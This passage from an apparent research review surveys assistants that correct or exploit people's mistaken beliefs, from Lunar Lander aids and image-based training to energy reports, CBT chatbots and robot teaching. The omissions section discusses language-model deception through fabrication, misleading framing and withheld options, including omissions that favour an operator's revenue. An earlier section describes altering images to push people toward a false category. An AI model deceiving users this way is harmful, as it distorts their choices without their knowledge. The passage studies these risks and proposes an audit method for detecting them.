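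The human study had only 12 participants, 11 of them men. In the lander task, everyone played unassisted first and assisted second, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The same problem affects the navigation task, where the assistant that had learned the misreading had to come last because it learned from the earlier rounds. The researchers point out that performance stayed roughly level during the unassisted rounds and improved sharply once the assistant started, which practice alone would not easily explain. They mixed or balanced the order in the digit and driving tasks.

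### Later work on what to show and when to speak

Video delay is a practical problem for people who drive vehicles remotely. Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation*, tested whether publicly released video models could compensate for it by predicting upcoming frames, without being further trained on driving footage. Five models each predicted the next eight frames of simulated driving, about half a second. None combined low error, control of that error from frame to frame, and enough speed to keep up with the camera. The test involved no human drivers.

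A preview can help in a more controlled setting. In *Visual-Haptic Model Mediated Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), 15 people performed ultrasound scans by remote control. They finished faster and reported less mental effort when they had a preview image. With the preview, a half-second delay made no significant difference to their effort or completion time, though 15 people could easily be too few to detect a modest difference.

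*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) applies the principle of the tilt indicator to reading. Some programs colour the words that most influenced an AI model's decision, but readers overestimate the importance of some coloured words and underestimate that of others. The researchers made the colour paler on words readers would overestimate and stronger on those they would underestimate.

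Other researchers have concentrated on spoken facts, where the assistant also has to decide whether to say anything. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, compare what a person would do with and without a fact. Their assistant gives the fact a score of

$$R = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{plan with the fact}\,\|\,\text{plan without it}\big) - C$$

where $C$ is the cost of speaking, and stays silent if no fact scores above zero. When a person looking for plates opens the fridge, for instance, the assistant tells them that the plates are on the coffee table. Unlike assistive state estimation, this method needs to know or guess the person's goal. The score also measures only how much the plan would change, so it is useful only if the assistant's facts are right. A false statement could change a plan just as much.

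Twelve people tried this assistant in a simulated household and completed tasks faster with it than with any alternative. One alternative, which mentioned objects at random, had done slightly better than a silent assistant with simulated people because it occasionally said something useful, but it did no better with real people because they stopped paying attention to it.

An assistant that speaks selectively also needs a good estimate of what the person already knows. The household robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* is built on the assumption that people notice everything in their field of view. An earlier model from the same line of work was built on a similar assumption, and its predictions of what users knew about their surroundings scored only 55% to 75% on average in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (2024).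 The users had probably seen most of what they got wrong, but had not taken it in or had forgotten it. Choosing which objects to mention is also difficult. With its designers' preferred instructions, 77% of the objects the household robot picked were relevant to the person's activity, but it picked only 41% of the relevant objects.

### Training people on altered images

All of these assistants have to be present when the person acts. If someone restored the accurate tilt line, a player who had relied on the exaggerated one would probably misjudge the tilt again. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) instead altered the images people learned from, to help them judge unaltered images later.

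They used an image classifier that had gone through adversarial training, which means learning from images altered to fool it. This makes a classifier's judgements more like a person's. For every image, the classifier produces a score for each category, called a logit. The higher the score for the correct category, the more often people recognise the image, so the researchers could rank images by difficulty. They could also calculate which changes to the pixels would make the correct category stand out most:

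$$x' = x + \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Big(L_{\text{true}}(x+\delta)-\frac{1}{|C|-1}\sum_{c\neq \text{true}}L_c(x+\delta)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ is the alteration, $\epsilon$ is the limit on its total size, $L_c$ is the score for category $c$, and $|C|$ is the number of categories. The alteration raises the score of the correct category and lowers the others. In pictures of one moth species, it enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings.

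The researchers first tried a simpler version on images of animals that people already knew. This version only raised the score for the correct animal. Each image appeared for 17 milliseconds. Accuracy was 75% on the original images and up to 84% on the altered ones. Three ordinary tools for improving light and contrast had no significant effect.

They then taught novices to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or two kinds of colon tissue. Each learner classified 128 training images and saw the correct answer after each one. In the L-WISE group, training began with easy, strongly altered images. The images gradually became harder and the alterations weaker, until the last quarter of training used ordinary images chosen at random. The control group saw ordinary images throughout. Both groups then took a test on 40 new, unaltered images without feedback.

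On the test, L-WISE increased learners' margin over guessing by 57.6% for moths, 72.3% for skin lesions and 33.1% for colon tissue. Guessing would get 25% of the moths right. The control group got 47% right and the L-WISE group 60%, so the margin grew from 22 points to 35. For skin lesions, accuracy rose by only nine points, from 38% to 47%, but the percentage gain was larger because the control group had barely beaten guessing. Training also took 20% to 23% less time with the same number of images.

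Learners got most of the benefit from only part of the method. Those who saw altered images of ordinary difficulty scored 58% on moths and 45% on skin lesions, as did those who saw unaltered images that were easier on average, in shuffled order. Neither group's scores differed significantly from those of full L-WISE, though L-WISE was the quickest. A teacher without image-altering software might therefore get much of the gain by choosing clearer examples, given a good way to judge which ones are clear.

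The test came in the same session as the training, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. The alterations can also make a category look more uniform than it is. Strongly altered pictures of benign moles tended to turn into smooth blobs, which contrast obviously with melanoma but don't show how much real moles vary. Talbot and colleagues warn of a more dangerous bias, because most of their images show pale skin. Enhancing the signs of melanoma in these images might teach learners what it looks like on pale skin and leave them worse at spotting it on dark skin.

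### The same technique in the wrong direction

The adversarially trained classifiers that help teach people by making a dog look more like a dog can also deceive them by making it look like something else. Two of the L-WISE researchers had already shown this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). The study used the same type of classifier as L-WISE to alter pictures of animals, then showed people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine categories it belonged to. When the alterations were meant only to disrupt recognition, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers chose a false category in advance, people picked it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations designed with an ordinary classifier, without adversarial training, had almost no effect on people.

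Much subtler changes have a much smaller effect. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. In some pairs, no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. People had unlimited time, yet they chose the version altered toward the named category roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. They had to pick one, so the result does not mean that they mistook a picture of something else for a cat.

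Such alterations might eventually be tailored to individuals. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), 246 people judged digits generated to lie on the border between two of a neural network's categories, such as 3 and 5. The researchers used these images to find differences in how people see the same picture, and then to manipulate those differences.

### Showing people how they compare with others

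Few people know whether their household uses more electricity than similar homes nearby, and a picture wouldn't show it. Home energy reports include this comparison, usually with advice on saving energy. Utilities have sent these reports for about two decades, so there is much more evidence about them than about any of the AI systems above.

The effects are real but small. ACEEE's *Home Energy Reports Deliver Real Savings* (2026), a review by an American energy-efficiency organisation, cites recent evaluations that found average savings of 0.31% to 2.29% for electricity and 0.11% to 1.4% for gas. Savings grow for the first two years and continue for as long as households receive the reports. *Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* covers climate-related behaviour more widely and estimates the effect of social comparison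 at 0.077 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.046 to 0.108. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. Plain information, such as statistics and energy labels, had an effect of 0.048.

A household that saves energy after a report may have corrected a false belief, but there are other explanations. J-PAL's *Opower*, a summary of research on the company behind many of these reports, describes households with daily meter readings that cut their use in the week a report arrived, then slowly returned to normal until the next one. A corrected belief should not wear off within weeks, so the reports probably worked partly as reminders. People may also be embarrassed to learn that their neighbours use less, in which case the report penalises energy use as well as changing beliefs. An accurate comparison also removes one reason to save for a household that had wrongly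 thought itself wasteful.

Trials that correct beliefs about other people's behaviour provide better evidence when they also measure those beliefs. Many students overestimate how much their peers approve of heavy drinking, and drink to fit in. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, a review of how beliefs lead to behaviour, explains that telling people the true norm can correct this mistake, but describes the effects of norm-based interventions on drinking, smoking and sexual practices as small.

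*Preventive Gambling Programs for Adolescents and Young Adults* summarises a trial with 136 young people, some of whom received computerised feedback on how much other students really gambled. A week later, they had sharply lowered their estimates of how much others gambled, and the feedback accounted for about 23% of the variation in those estimates. They also took fewer risks than the control group in two laboratory games, which is evidence that their behaviour changed as well as their beliefs, though it does not show that they gambled less. In *A social norms campaign based positive intervention aimed at promoting protective behaviours*, students' estimates of what their peers thought and did also moved closer to the truth. These interventions use true figures, unlike the false step counts that researchers have shown to users of activity trackers.

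### Changing how a person interprets what they observe

Cognitive restructuring, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy, leaves the observation as it is and changes what the person infers from it. The person writes down what happened and what they concluded, looks for evidence for and against the conclusion, and tries to find an interpretation that fits the evidence better.

The shoulder patient, for example, has an ache on 40% of mornings even after progress, so an ache should lower her estimate of having made progress only to 0.33. If she thinks the figure is 10%, the same ache lowers her estimate to 0.11, and she may conclude that the treatment has failed. An assistant that worked like the tilt indicator would leave this misreading in place and choose a display to offset it. Cognitive restructuring would have her question the 10%, perhaps by checking her diary for aches on days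 when the shoulder later turned out to have improved. If this works, she will interpret the next ache more accurately without an assistant.

Language models can guide people through these steps. *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2024) tested such a tool with 15,531 visitors to a mental health website. Negative emotions became less intense for 67% of participants, and 65% reported that the tool helped them overcome a negative thought. Adolescents benefited less, though simpler wording improved their results. These figures are self-ratings from a single session, and some participants would probably have felt better after writing about the problem without a language model.

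*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) compared four weeks of access to Therabot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, with a place on a waiting list. The 210 participants had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points without it. Changing how people interpret their situation, known as cognitive restructuring, is only one part of this kind of therapy, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from it. People on a waiting list also know they are not yet getting help, which can make a treatment look better than it would against another form of support.

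Both studies measured how people felt, but neither checked whether people's new interpretations were more accurate, so a comforting but false interpretation could also have improved the scores. Someone who thinks a colleague is angry with them may be right, and a language model can't verify this from that person's account alone.

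## Changing which options a person sees

A patient can know how far her shoulder has recovered and still misjudge her options. She may not know that a shorter session exists, or she may know but doubt that she can finish it. Or she may do it every day but attribute her recovery to time. An app would have to correct each mistake differently, because each concerns a different part of the Markov decision process.

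### Missing, doubted and miscredited actions

The chainworld offers only two actions, exercising or skipping, so Nofshin and colleagues would have to extend it to represent a choice between a long session and a short one. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) models options that a person has never heard of. In each state $s$, the person knows a set of actions $A_0(s)$, which may be only part of the real set $A(s)$. She plans correctly, but only over the actions she knows. The patient who knows only of the long session therefore never considers the short one. Unlike someone who underrates the short session, she can't correct her mistake by trying it, because she doesn't know it exists.

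Halpern and colleagues model people who suspect that they are unaware of some actions by adding an "explore" action, which may reveal new ones. Exploring can become more likely to succeed as the search goes on, as when someone looks for the power button on a new phone and each failed press rules out a place. It can also become less likely to succeed, since a mathematician who keeps failing to find a proof has more and more reason to think that none exists. If the chance of success is too low, no learning method can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, even for someone who knows that exactly one action is missing and how much it is worth.

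Not searching for other options can also be reasonable. Suppose the effort and embarrassment of asking the physiotherapist about alternatives have a value of −0.2 for the patient, and she sees a 10% chance of hearing about a session that would make continuing worth +0.95. The expected gain from asking is 0.095, which is less than 0.2, so she doesn't ask. An app can mention the short session so that she doesn't have to ask.

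A patient who knows about the session may still expect to fail at it. Psychologists call a person's belief that they can carry out an action self-efficacy. The chance of progress she plans with is then a product,

$$\hat p = c \times p$$

where $c$ is the chance she gives herself of completing a session properly and $p$ is the chance that a completed session brings progress. If she puts $c$ at 0.6 and $p$ at 0.5, she plans with 0.3. Continuing looks worth −2.23 to her, exactly as it did to the doubtful patient. But she already knows the true odds, so hearing them won't help.

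Wrong attribution instead affects the transition for doing nothing. Suppose the shoulder improves only with exercise, but the patient thinks it would heal just as fast without it. She is right about what follows a session, so exercising looks worth +0.95, but skipping looks worth +5.48 because she expects the same recovery without the effort. A chart of her progress would not change her mind, since it would only show that the shoulder is healing, which she already believes.

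### Bringing more options to mind

Problem-solving therapy trains people to define a problem, list several possible solutions, choose one and check whether it worked. *Problem-solving therapy for depression* (2009), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found it as effective as medication and other psychosocial therapies, and more effective than no treatment or than support and attention alone. A later meta-analysis of trials in adults put its advantage over control groups at 0.79 standard deviations, which would be a large effect. Much of this may come from weak trials and from publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes more readily than failures. The advantage falls to 0.28 among trials with a low risk of bias, after a correction for missing studies. The trials measured depression, so they can't show whether patients got better because they considered more solutions.

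A laboratory game comes closer to isolating the effect of a suggestion. Players choose between baskets of prizes and spend 2 points for each look at what a basket contains, so researchers can see which baskets a player examined as well as which one they took. In some rounds, a suggestion highlights one basket at the start, or adds a sixth basket after the player has chosen, and shows one of its contents for free. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) used this game, originally designed for people, to test language models and found them hypersensitive to the suggestions. A designer who tests suggestions on users simulated by language models may therefore overestimate how much the suggestions will sway real users.

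People also forget familiar options at the moment they could use them. If-then plans, or implementation intentions, tie an action to a cue: "If I put the kettle on in the morning, then I will do my shoulder exercises." In the model, such a plan returns the action to $A_0(s)$ in a state where it tends to drop out, and the patient's beliefs about what the action leads to need not change.

Estimates of how well these plans work have shrunk. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites an early estimate of 0.65 standard deviations across many kinds of goal. It also cites later work on planning and health behaviour, where effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when people reported their own behaviour and from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger,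 2026) reports that three earlier meta-analyses on healthy eating found effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, and that correcting the last for publication bias reduced it to 0.12.

Those three also counted looser kinds of planning. Melum and Martiny-Huenger included only trials of strict if-then plans in which the control group was also encouraged to eat more fruit and vegetables. Across 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults, the planners reported eating 0.29 more portions a day than the control group, an effect size of 0.20. The results showed no strong sign of publication bias, but every trial relied on participants' own reports of what they ate.

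### Convincing people that they can do it

A physiotherapist can raise a patient's self-efficacy by starting with an exercise she is sure to manage. *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions* (2016) examined whether changing this belief changes behaviour. Across experiments in which a randomly assigned treatment had significantly raised self-efficacy, behaviour improved by 0.47 standard deviations. This estimate applies only to treatments that raise self-efficacy, and many don't. In *Do self-management interventions improve self-efficacy and health-related quality of life after stroke?*, 20 trials together showed a gain in self-efficacy of only 0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.18).

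Other programmes have done better. *Effectiveness of therapeutic patient education interventions for chronic diseases* found a gain of 0.43 across 37 studies. Correcting for publication bias unusually raised this to 0.60, by adding ten supposedly missing studies with larger effects. Journals seldom reject studies for finding large benefits, so the lopsided results may instead reflect real differences between the programmes, and 0.43 is the safer figure. *The impact of self-modeling on athletic performance and self-efficacy* found that self-modelling, in which people watch recordings of themselves performing well, raised self-efficacy by 0.62, but this estimate comes from only six studies and has a confidence interval of 0.14 to 1.08.

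An app should find out how often the patient actually completes a session before it tries to raise her confidence. With $p$ at 0.5, she will exercise only if she estimates $c$ to be above about 0.85. If she completes nine sessions in ten, a record of them could persuade her to exercise. If she completes six in ten, her low confidence is accurate and she needs an easier exercise. A video of her best attempts would mislead her in that case.

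### Judging what caused an outcome

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling events through one's own actions. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of sense of agency research, describes delaying the outcome of an action as a common way to weaken this feeling in the laboratory. In *The Sense of Agency Is More Sensitive to Manipulations of Outcome*, people became less likely to report "it was me" as the delay grew from 100 to 600 milliseconds. Delay also affects learning. In one experiment in *How agency shapes behavior and performance*, 24 participants formed a stronger association between a stimulus and their response when the response had an immediate effect than when the effect came 600 milliseconds later.

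A shoulder takes weeks to respond to exercise, so a patient can't rely on how it feels to judge whether her exercises are working. An app could compare her progress in weeks when she exercised with her progress in weeks when she didn't. The comparison could still mislead her if she tends to skip sessions when her shoulder is already doing badly.

People can also take credit for what a machine has done. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, the computer secretly ignored key presses that would have turned the dot away from the square. Yet students reported more control in these trials. The computer's help accounted for 36% of the variation in ratings not explained by the experiment's other factors (partial eta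 squared = 0.36). The difference appeared only at the two longer delays, where the help also made students faster. The students seem to have judged their control by how well they did.

Some Lunar Lander players felt they understood the physics better once software was translating their inputs, and they may have made the same inference. An assistant that silently corrects people's mistakes can therefore give them a false idea of what they can do without it.

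Some people act as if their choice could affect something already settled. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) offered participants two boxes. Box A held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They learned that an AI had predicted their choice, and that Box B held the $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take it alone. The contents were already fixed, so taking both always paid a dollar more than taking only Box B.

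In the larger of two studies, 45% of people who simply read about the AI's prediction gave up the sure dollar, compared with 15.3% when a random draw had filled the box. Across both studies, the prediction multiplied the odds of giving it up by 3.39, even though no AI had predicted anything. In a later study, one group played five rounds in which the prediction was always that they would take both boxes. In the last round, 30.6% still took only Box B, although they could see that the predictions were often wrong.

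A person who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted has a reason to leave the dollar, so Naito and Shirado don't call leaving it irrational. Predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI predictions in a study with written scenarios. Everyone in these experiments could see both options, but the prediction changed how they reasoned about them. A physiotherapy app that tells a patient she will probably skip tomorrow's session might have a similar effect.

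### How AI suggestions widen or narrow the choice

In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors. They randomly assigned each person to work alone or with one of four versions of a language model. The version that rewrote people's ideas improved their quality, as judged by car industry experts, but made ideas more alike across the group and left people feeling less ownership of them. The version that asked questions also produced high-quality ideas, but people kept their sense of ownership and the ideas became more diverse. A second experiment, with 640 people working on product ideas, supported these findings. On this evidence, an app would do better to ask a patient what might make a session easier to fit in before offering its own answer.

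Diversity here means differences between people, so each person could be considering more options than before while everyone considers the same ones. The experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) are closer to everyday choices. Participants who used an AI made more similar decisions and moved toward the considerations it raised in conversation. They also did better on tasks with a correct answer, so some of this convergence was an improvement.

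A 2024 experiment described in *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) is clearer evidence that AI can narrow the options people consider. People who used an image generator for inspiration often copied its images, and their designs were less varied and less original than those of people who used an image search or nothing.

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), one user of Amazon's assistant Rufus complained of seeing fewer options at a time than in a manual search. An assistant can also change which options a person sees without changing how many. In the economic model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a consumer compares two products whether or not they use an AI assistant. The assistant can bring in a product from outside the shopping platform, which then replaces one the consumer would otherwise have compared.

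The same model includes an AI agent that selects a product for the consumer, who then skips the comparison. The choice then depends more on how widely the agent searches than on which products the consumer would have considered. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), most agents contacted only a few businesses even when they had many more search results, and they tended to accept early proposals. Raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced consumer welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, and by more with the other models. Newer models may search better.

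### Why omissions are hard to detect

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, distinguishes fabrication from omission and from true statements that mislead through framing or selective emphasis. A fact-checker can catch a fabrication by checking each statement against the evidence, but can't catch an omitted option this way because the system made no statement about it.

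The cost of an omission is the gap between the best real option and the best known one:

$$L(s)=\max_{a\in A(s)}Q(s,a)\;-\max_{a\in A_0(s)}Q(s,a)$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the true value of an action to the person. Suppose an app describes the long session to the patient with perfect accuracy. She works out, correctly, that continuing with it is worth −3.57, and quits, which is worth 0. With the short session, continuing would have been worth 0.95, so the omission costs her 0.95 even though everything the app told her was true. She won't complain about an option she doesn't know she missed, and her records will look like those of someone who dislikes exercise.

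A reviewer can't treat every omission as a fault either, because any useful answer leaves most things out. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) counts withholding as deceptive only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. Leaving out irrelevant details or openly declining to answer doesn't qualify. One conversation will rarely provide that evidence. The patient loses the same 0.95 whether the app was steering her, was keeping its answer brief, or had no data on the short session, so a reviewer should measure omissions before looking for a motive.

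### Checking suggestions against an independent list

To measure omissions, a reviewer needs a list of options that doesn't come from the system:

1. Write a set of realistic cases, with enough detail for a specialist to judge which options would suit each person.
2. Ask several specialists and several patients to list options separately, before any of them see the system's answers. Include stopping, waiting and getting help elsewhere.
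3. Merge the lists, and have the specialists rate how well each option suits each case.
4. Put every case to the system many times in different words, and record which options each answer mentions.
5. Find the best-rated options that the system rarely mentions. These matter more than the total, since an answer could mention twenty options and omit the best.
6. Ask the system about those options directly. If it describes them accurately, the fault is in how it selects options. If it can't, the fault is in its information.
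7. Check whether the system omits options that earn its operator nothing more often than equally suitable ones that earn money. Then repeat the test without any commercial instructions.

Suppose the long session appears in 96 of 100 answers and the short one in 12. If the answers are independent, a patient who asks three times has a 68% chance of never hearing about the short session. An option that never appears in 100 answers could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

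A second language model is a poor substitute for the people in step 2, because it may miss the same options. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that AI-generated product ideas resembled one another more than human ones did. Generating more AI ideas covered more of the range of human ideas, and coverage was still growing at 1,000 ideas, but some parts of that range remained hard to reach. The AI's ideas were seven times as likely as human ideas to rank in the top tenth for appeal to buyers, so a reviewer should add any good option that the system suggests and the people missed.

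The merged list will miss some options too, but if two groups work separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many. If one group lists 20 options, the other lists 15 and 12 appear on both lists, the merged list has 23. The second group found 12 of the first group's 20, or 60%. If it found the same share of all options, there are 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 in total, so two are missing from the merged list. The real number missing is probably higher, because both groups will tend to think of the same obvious options.

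## Changing what a person expects an action to lead to

With three steps to go, the shoulder patient continues only if she believes a session has more than about a 0.43 chance of bringing progress. Raising her estimate from 0.42 to 0.44 therefore keeps her exercising, but she still quits if it rises from 0.1 to 0.4, even though that correction is fifteen times as large.

The threshold depends on how far she has to go. Recovery is worth 10 to her, and a session every day forever would also cost her 10 in today's terms, so continuing breaks even when $q^k$ is exactly one half. Solving for the chance of progress gives

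$$p^{*}=\frac{(1-\gamma)\,q}{\gamma\,(1-q)}, \qquad q = 2^{-1/k}$$

| Steps to go | Lowest believed chance at which she continues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 7 or more | None |

The doubtful patient, who believes the chance is 0.3, quits with three steps to go but would carry on with two. If the true chance is 0.5, telling her so helps her with three steps to go, because it persuades her to continue. With four to go, she would still quit, and that would be the better choice by her own standards.

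This makes the average change in belief a poor predictor of the average change in behaviour. If an app raised every patient's estimate by 0.1, then among patients with three steps to go, it would change the behaviour of only those who started between 0.33 and 0.43.

### Speeding up what a person would learn anyway

People correct many expectations by acting and seeing what happens. The results can take weeks to appear with a shoulder but appear within a second with a robot arm, and a robot can influence what its operator sees. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) used this influence to teach people how an unfamiliar robot arm moves.

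They treat learning as a dynamical system, meaning something whose condition changes over time according to a rule. What changes here is the person's belief:

$$\theta^{t+1} = f_L(\theta^{0},\, x^{0:t+1},\, u_H^{0:t})$$

where $\theta$ is the person's current idea of how the arm moves, $x$ is what they have seen it do, $u_H$ is the commands they have given, and $f_L$ is the rule by which they learn. Nobody knows this rule, so the researchers estimate it from recordings of people practising. They look for the rule that makes the recorded commands most probable, assuming that each command was roughly the best one given what the person believed at that moment. Reddy and colleagues made the same assumption about planning in their Lunar Lander study, but they held the player's beliefs fixed.

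Letting beliefs change makes the calculation far harder, because each new belief gives the person a new planning problem. Tian and colleagues get around this with a linear-quadratic approximation. They suppose that the person expects the arm's next position to be a linear function of its present position and the command, and dislikes error and effort in proportion to their squares:

$$x^{t+1} = Ax^t + Bu_H^t, \qquad r_H = -x^{\top}Qx - u_H^{\top}Ru_H$$

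The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe the believed physics, and $Q$ and $R$ describe how much error and effort matter. Problems of this form have an exact solution. The best command is $u_H^* = -Kx$, where $K$ is a matrix computed from the other four with a standard equation. A program can therefore compute what a person with any given belief would do without solving a new learning problem each time. It can also compute how a slightly different belief would change the commands, which it needs to improve its estimate of $f_L$. However, the beliefs must be simple. In the study with people, four numbers described how strongly the arm responded and how far it drifted.

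The robot then plans in an MDP whose state includes the person's belief as well as the arm's position. Its reward is

$$r_R = -\|\theta_H-\theta^*\|^2 - \|u-u_H\|^2$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true physics and $u$ is the movement the arm makes, an even blend of the person's command and the robot's own. The robot loses reward while the person's belief is wrong, and also whenever it departs from the person's command. With simulated learners, it corrected beliefs much faster than unaided practice did, and it usually stopped intervening once they were accurate. The exception was a simulated learner who ignored small surprises, whom the robot kept pushing.

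Twelve people practised without help to supply the data on learning. Ten others then pointed a finger at a webcam to steer a real robot arm around four targets, while the arm drifted in a direction the researchers had set. Each person faced one drift with the robot's teaching and a different drift without it, and had three attempts of about a minute at each. Their commands were significantly closer to ideal with the teaching (F(1,19) = 12.94, p = 0.001).

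The robot taught by exaggerating the drift at first. Suppose an arm drifts 10 millimetres with each movement. The operator expects no drift, and after each movement she closes a fifth of the gap between what she expected and what she saw. After three movements she expects 4.9 millimetres. If the robot shows her 20 millimetres each time, she expects 9.8 instead, and the robot can stop exaggerating. But an operator who closes half the gap each time would by then expect 17.5 millimetres, which is further from the true 10 than 4.9 is. The right amount of exaggeration therefore depends on how fast a person learns, but Tian and colleagues used a single average model of learning for everyone.

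Participants' beliefs couldn't be observed directly, so better understanding was inferred from better commands. Participants noticed no significant improvement in their performance or understanding, perhaps because the sessions were short. The method also assumes that the operator attributes the whole movement to the arm's physics. If an operator's fault is short-sighted planning, the model will represent it as a false belief about the arm, and the robot may teach her something she didn't need to learn.

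People also adapt to a robot over many encounters. For example, a driver may gradually shift from defensive to aggressive driving around an autonomous car. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) therefore models these slower changes separately from a person's immediate reaction.

### Leaving the belief alone

The software in the 2018 Lunar Lander study helped players without teaching them anything. For each input $a^h$, it chose the action

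$$a = \arg\min_{a'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_{\text{believed}}(s' \mid s,a^h)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a')\big)$$

which is the action whose real result comes closest to what the player expected. On average, players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which let them steady the craft with quick bursts of its engines. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. Reddy and colleagues balanced the order of assisted and unassisted play, so practice is an unlikely explanation.

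*Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) describes all such assistance as a change to the system the user operates. On that view, translating commands changes the real transitions, not the user's perception of them. A player who underestimates gravity is roughly right about the assisted craft, but wrong again when the software is off. Translation suits a person who will always have the software, but someone who may have to manage without it needs a more accurate belief.

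Some researchers have tried to help people and teach them at the same time. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) compared how learners drove a simulated racing car with and without assistance. If a skill improved sharply with assistance, the learner was probably ready to learn it, so the system coached that skill next. In a study with 50 people, coached drivers improved more than those who practised alone.

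Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, built the same comparison into the controls. They score each state by

$$\phi(s)=\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{assisted from } s]-\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{alone from } s]$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task. The system steers learners toward states with a high score, and the published algorithm reduces its help there, because learners can tell what their own actions did only when the help is slight. This needs no model of how people learn. The researchers regard assumptions such as Tian and colleagues' linear-quadratic one as too strong. Without a model of the learner's beliefs, though, the system can't aim at a particular mistake.

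Thirty people practised racing and thirty practised parallel parking, either alone, with this system, or with ordinary blended control, in which the software supplied 80% of the steering and pedal input. Racers who had used the new system then improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as those who had used blended control. Among people who practised parking, the gains when parking from an unfamiliar angle were more than seven times as large with the new system as with blended control. Racers using the new system also had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as those who practised alone. But the solo racers improved their lap times most, so practising alone may be a better way to gain speed where crashes do no harm, as in a simulator. The tests came straight after the practice and measured driving, so they don't show how long the gains last or which beliefs changed.

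### Telling pupils what schooling pays

A robot can let its operator find out within minutes what an action leads to. But a boy deciding whether to stay at school will not see the consequences of his choice for years, so he has to rely on what others tell him.

*The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (Jensen, 2010) surveyed 2,250 boys in the Dominican Republic in their last year of compulsory schooling. Men who had finished secondary school earned 41% more than men who had finished only primary school. The boys expected a difference of 9%, and 42% of them expected none. More than 70% said they knew about earnings mainly from people in their community. Leaving school was a sensible choice given these expectations, which made it worth 11% more than staying on at a discount rate of 5% a year, before counting the costs of school.

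At randomly chosen schools, interviewers twice read boys the measured average earnings for each level of education and told them that these averages didn't predict what any one of them would earn. Four to six months later, the extra monthly earnings that boys expected from finishing secondary school had grown by 366 pesos more among informed boys than among the others. This closed a little over a third of the distance to the measured difference of 1,299 pesos. Most of the change came from informed boys lowering their estimates of earnings without secondary school. Over the next four years, informed boys completed 0.20 more years of school on average, but the rise in the share who finished secondary school, from 30% to 32%, was not significant.

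Boys from poorer households changed their beliefs almost as much as boys from better-off households (by 344 pesos compared with 386), but their schooling rose by a negligible 0.04 years, compared with 0.33. If a family can't pay for school or borrow the money, staying in school is not an available action, however worthwhile it looks. J-PAL's *Impact of Information on the Returns to Education* reports an overall gain of 0.23 years of schooling per $100 spent, and suggests adding programmes that address the costs of schooling for the poorest children.

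The average effect across similar trials is smaller. *Changing Perceptions of Educational Returns in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Evans and Mendez Acosta, 2024) combined 13 trials, including Jensen's. On average, the information made beliefs more accurate by 0.08 standard deviations and raised school participation by 0.02 and learning by 0.05. Some pupils in these trials never received the information. In the first round of a programme in Peru, for example, only a third of the urban schools assigned to show the videos did so. The programmes can still be worth running because they cost little, about 8 cents per pupil in one trial in Madagascar.

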